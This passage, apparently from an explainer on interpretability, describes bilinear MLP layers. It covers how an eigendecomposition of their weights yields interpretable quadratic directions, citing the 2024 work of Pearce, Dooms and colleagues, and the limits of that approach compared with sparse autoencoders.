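Another approach is to choose layers that have no regions. A *bilinear* layer multiplies two weighted sums of the same input, so each unit outputs (w·x)(v·x) without any gate. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, analyze such layers from their weights alone. Any weighted sum of the units' outputs is a quadratic function of x, and an *eigendecomposition* rewrites it as

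λ1(e1·x)² + λ2(e2·x)² + ⋯,

where the e's are perpendicular directions of length 1 and each λ is a positive or negative number. Each term measures how much of the input lies along one direction, squares it and counts it for or against the output. For example, a unit that multiplies x1 + x2 by x1 − x2 computes x1² − x2². Its directions are the two input axes, with λ's of 1 and −1, so the unit compares the sizes of the two inputs. The slope of this function is different at every point, but one formula describes it for every input.

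Pearce and colleagues report that a few interpretable directions dominate in toy tasks, image classification and language modeling. They also report that bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones. Low rank is more informative here than it was for the detached Jacobian, because this matrix comes from the weights and has to work for all inputs, not just one.

An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), gives a reason to leave data out of the analysis. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, learn them from a model's activations on a data set, so the features may not apply to unfamiliar inputs. Decomposing the weights requires no data set, but the results still depend on how the model was trained, since weight decay and added noise made the directions easier to interpret.

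Using bilinear layers means building and training a new model with them, so they don't explain existing ReLU networks. The simple formula also covers only one layer. A second layer gives products of four inputs, a third gives products of eight, and a language model adds attention between the layers.
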